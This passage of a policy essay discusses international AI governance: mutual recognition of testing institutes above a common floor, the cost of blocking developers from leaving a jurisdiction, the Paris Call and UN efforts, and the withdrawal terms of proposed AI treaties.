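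Open weights are easy to test, since any government can download them without the developer's permission. But if governments find a problem after thousands of people have copied the model, they can do little more than warn the public and keep forks out of regulated products.

### Recognizing other methods above a floor

States can set a common minimum and still let each country choose how to meet it. Chinese aviation law recognizes foreign crew licenses if the requirements for getting them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. A country can train its pilots its own way, and they don't have to qualify again for China.

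For AI, the minimum standard for testing institutes could be the ability to find dangerous capabilities. Several governments could prepare 20 models that they know can help with a serious cyberattack, and agree to recognize any institute whose method detects at least 19. One institute might use human experts for six weeks and another an automated test that takes a day. The institutes could compete on speed and cost but couldn't attract developers by missing more dangers. The governments would also need to include harmless models in the trial, or an institute could pass by calling every model dangerous.

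The floor needs regular revision because a model can pass one test and fail a harder one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but several people did within five days after the developers opened the challenge to the public.

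Countries also have to decide whether to repeat each other's tests. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which manages standards for electrical goods, doesn't allow countries to duplicate tests, partly to stop them from using extra checks for political purposes. American aviation officials assess foreign regulators themselves. The aviation approach seems safer for AI while experts still disagree about how to test a model. A government could accept most foreign results but repeat a sample.

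Only some AI rules need a common international minimum. The Institute for Law & AI compared policy areas and found strong benefits from international rules on model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management, but lower or mixed benefits from those on data privacy and bias. Countries could agree on which dangerous capabilities to test for and still differ on how a bank may use AI to assess loans.

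Two governments that trust each other's regulators can start mutual recognition without a global treaty. Lancieri and colleagues cite merger review, where countries' approaches converged because a single objection could block a large international deal. They add that industrial policy is now undoing some of this cooperation, which is a bad sign for AI. Mutual recognition also places no limits on a fork beyond the tests the original developer had to pass before release.

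The table compares the remedies, assuming that governments enforce them well.

| Remedy | Moving the company | Moving the computing | Withdrawing a product | Open weights and forks | Parallel institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on sale and use | Removes the gain | Removes the gain | Stays open | Covers business products | Still bind sales outside the zone |
| Host-state controls | Can block it | Can limit it | Stays open | Work only before release | Can block a move to a foreign zone |
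| Chip and cloud controls | Make it harder | Can block large training runs | Stays open | Slow new models | Can deny a zone its chips |
| Club of certified states | Makes leaving the club costly | Makes leaving the club costly | Costs more as the club grows | Works mainly before release | Zones must meet the minimum |
| Mutual recognition above a floor | Removes the gain from weaker tests | Removes the gain from weaker tests | Less tempting if one test serves many markets | Works mainly before release | Allowed above the floor |

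Companies can still withdraw from a market because a government can't easily force them to sell there. The best it can do is make compliance cheaper, which mutual recognition does by replacing many tests with one.

### What a closed exit costs

A developer may want to leave because its host country's rules are too weak. Anthropic wanted limits on military use that the US government would not accept. If the government can stop such a company from leaving, the company may have to choose between its safety policy and its business.

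Blocking exit also protects regulators from the consequences of their mistakes. If a required test costs more than the harm it prevents, some developers will leave if they can, and the regulator has to ask why. When they can't leave, they keep paying for the test and the regulator may never notice the problem. Agreement among many states could spread such a mistake worldwide, or spread a rule that is too weak. Lancieri and colleagues worry most that companies will persuade governments to harmonize around light regulation that serves the companies' interests.

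Supporters of closed exits can reply that developers still have voice, courts and trial periods, but voice favors companies with access to officials. In September 2026, President Trump brought together leading AI executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A start-up with a legitimate complaint about a test is unlikely to get such a meeting, and the people the test protects are even less likely to get one.

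Courts can narrow a bad rule while the company stays where it is. Read literally, the U.S. Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, first passed in 1984, made it a crime to break a website's terms of service. Courts eventually adopted narrower readings, but only after prosecutors had charged several people under the broad one. A delay of years would matter more in AI, where a company can lose its market in months. Courts also can't help where they can't review the decision, as with China's order against Manus.

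Trial periods make governments review a rule even if nobody sues. One would have suited the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress regulated digital tape recorders because it expected them to become common in American homes. The law excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives, so it did not cover an early MP3 player that copied files from a computer. But Finke notes that AI developers who expected a limit to lapse on a fixed date could prepare to expand as soon as it did, and that interest groups could concentrate their lobbying on the renewal.

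Together, these safeguards could correct many overly strict rules in a country with independent courts. They work less well when every country uses the same test, because nobody can see how a different one would have performed. They may also fail a developer whose government demands a dangerous use of its models and wins in court.

A club could keep some of the benefits of exit by letting developers move freely between members. A company could then leave a bad regulator or an overbearing government without escaping the minimum rules that all members share. Large states would probably resist letting their leading developers leave, and Redwood expects Washington to block moves even to allies. They have less reason to hold on to smaller companies, whose departures could still show which regulators were doing a poor job.

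### Where international agreement stands

No global agreement yet sets binding safety tests for frontier models. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were failing to keep up with the technology, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). allAfrica reported that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI before.

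UN Secretary-General António Guterres set his one-year deadline for a global framework at the Barbados summit in November, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wants the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and help for countries that can't carry them out alone. The next day he told the Security Council that states should also agree on common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press for the deadline.

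The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is further along, but its commitments are loose. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the official text, lists nine governments and nine companies as first signatories, which differs from the count in early press reports. By the Barbados summit, 18 heads of state and government had signed. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public collection of non-sensitive results, both of which would make mutual recognition easier. French President Emmanuel Macron wants countries to make acceptance of the principles a condition of market access, which could turn the voluntary declaration into something closer to a club.

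The text does little about forks. Developers promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", which leaves out downloaded copies. They also acknowledge the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, but promise no specific measure against it.

Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, neither of which had signed the Paris Call when it was announced.

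### How states could leave an AI treaty

States can exit rules too, so a treaty needs withdrawal terms. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, while the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years. Several arms treaties let a state leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave a treaty with Russia on missile defenses.

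The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw. During that year, the departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other states could sabotage the project or, as a last resort, attack it. These terms might deter a small country, but they would be hard to impose on the United States or China. Those two would be the first members of the council that runs the treaty, and either could veto a surprise inspection of its own sites. Each would keep its own intelligence effort to watch the other.

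Finke proposes a more flexible agreement that would limit training for five years while a new organization worked out when it would be safe to raise the limit. If the members could not agree by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A state could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest frontier data center took roughly that long to build, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause.

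Easy withdrawal makes a treaty less secure, but very strict withdrawal terms may discourage states from joining or lead them to cheat instead of leaving openly. A state that gives notice at least warns the others. But four months' notice would leave little time to negotiate, especially if the departing state already had the chips to start a larger training run as soon as the notice expired.

Both proposals assume that the United States and China would join. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.
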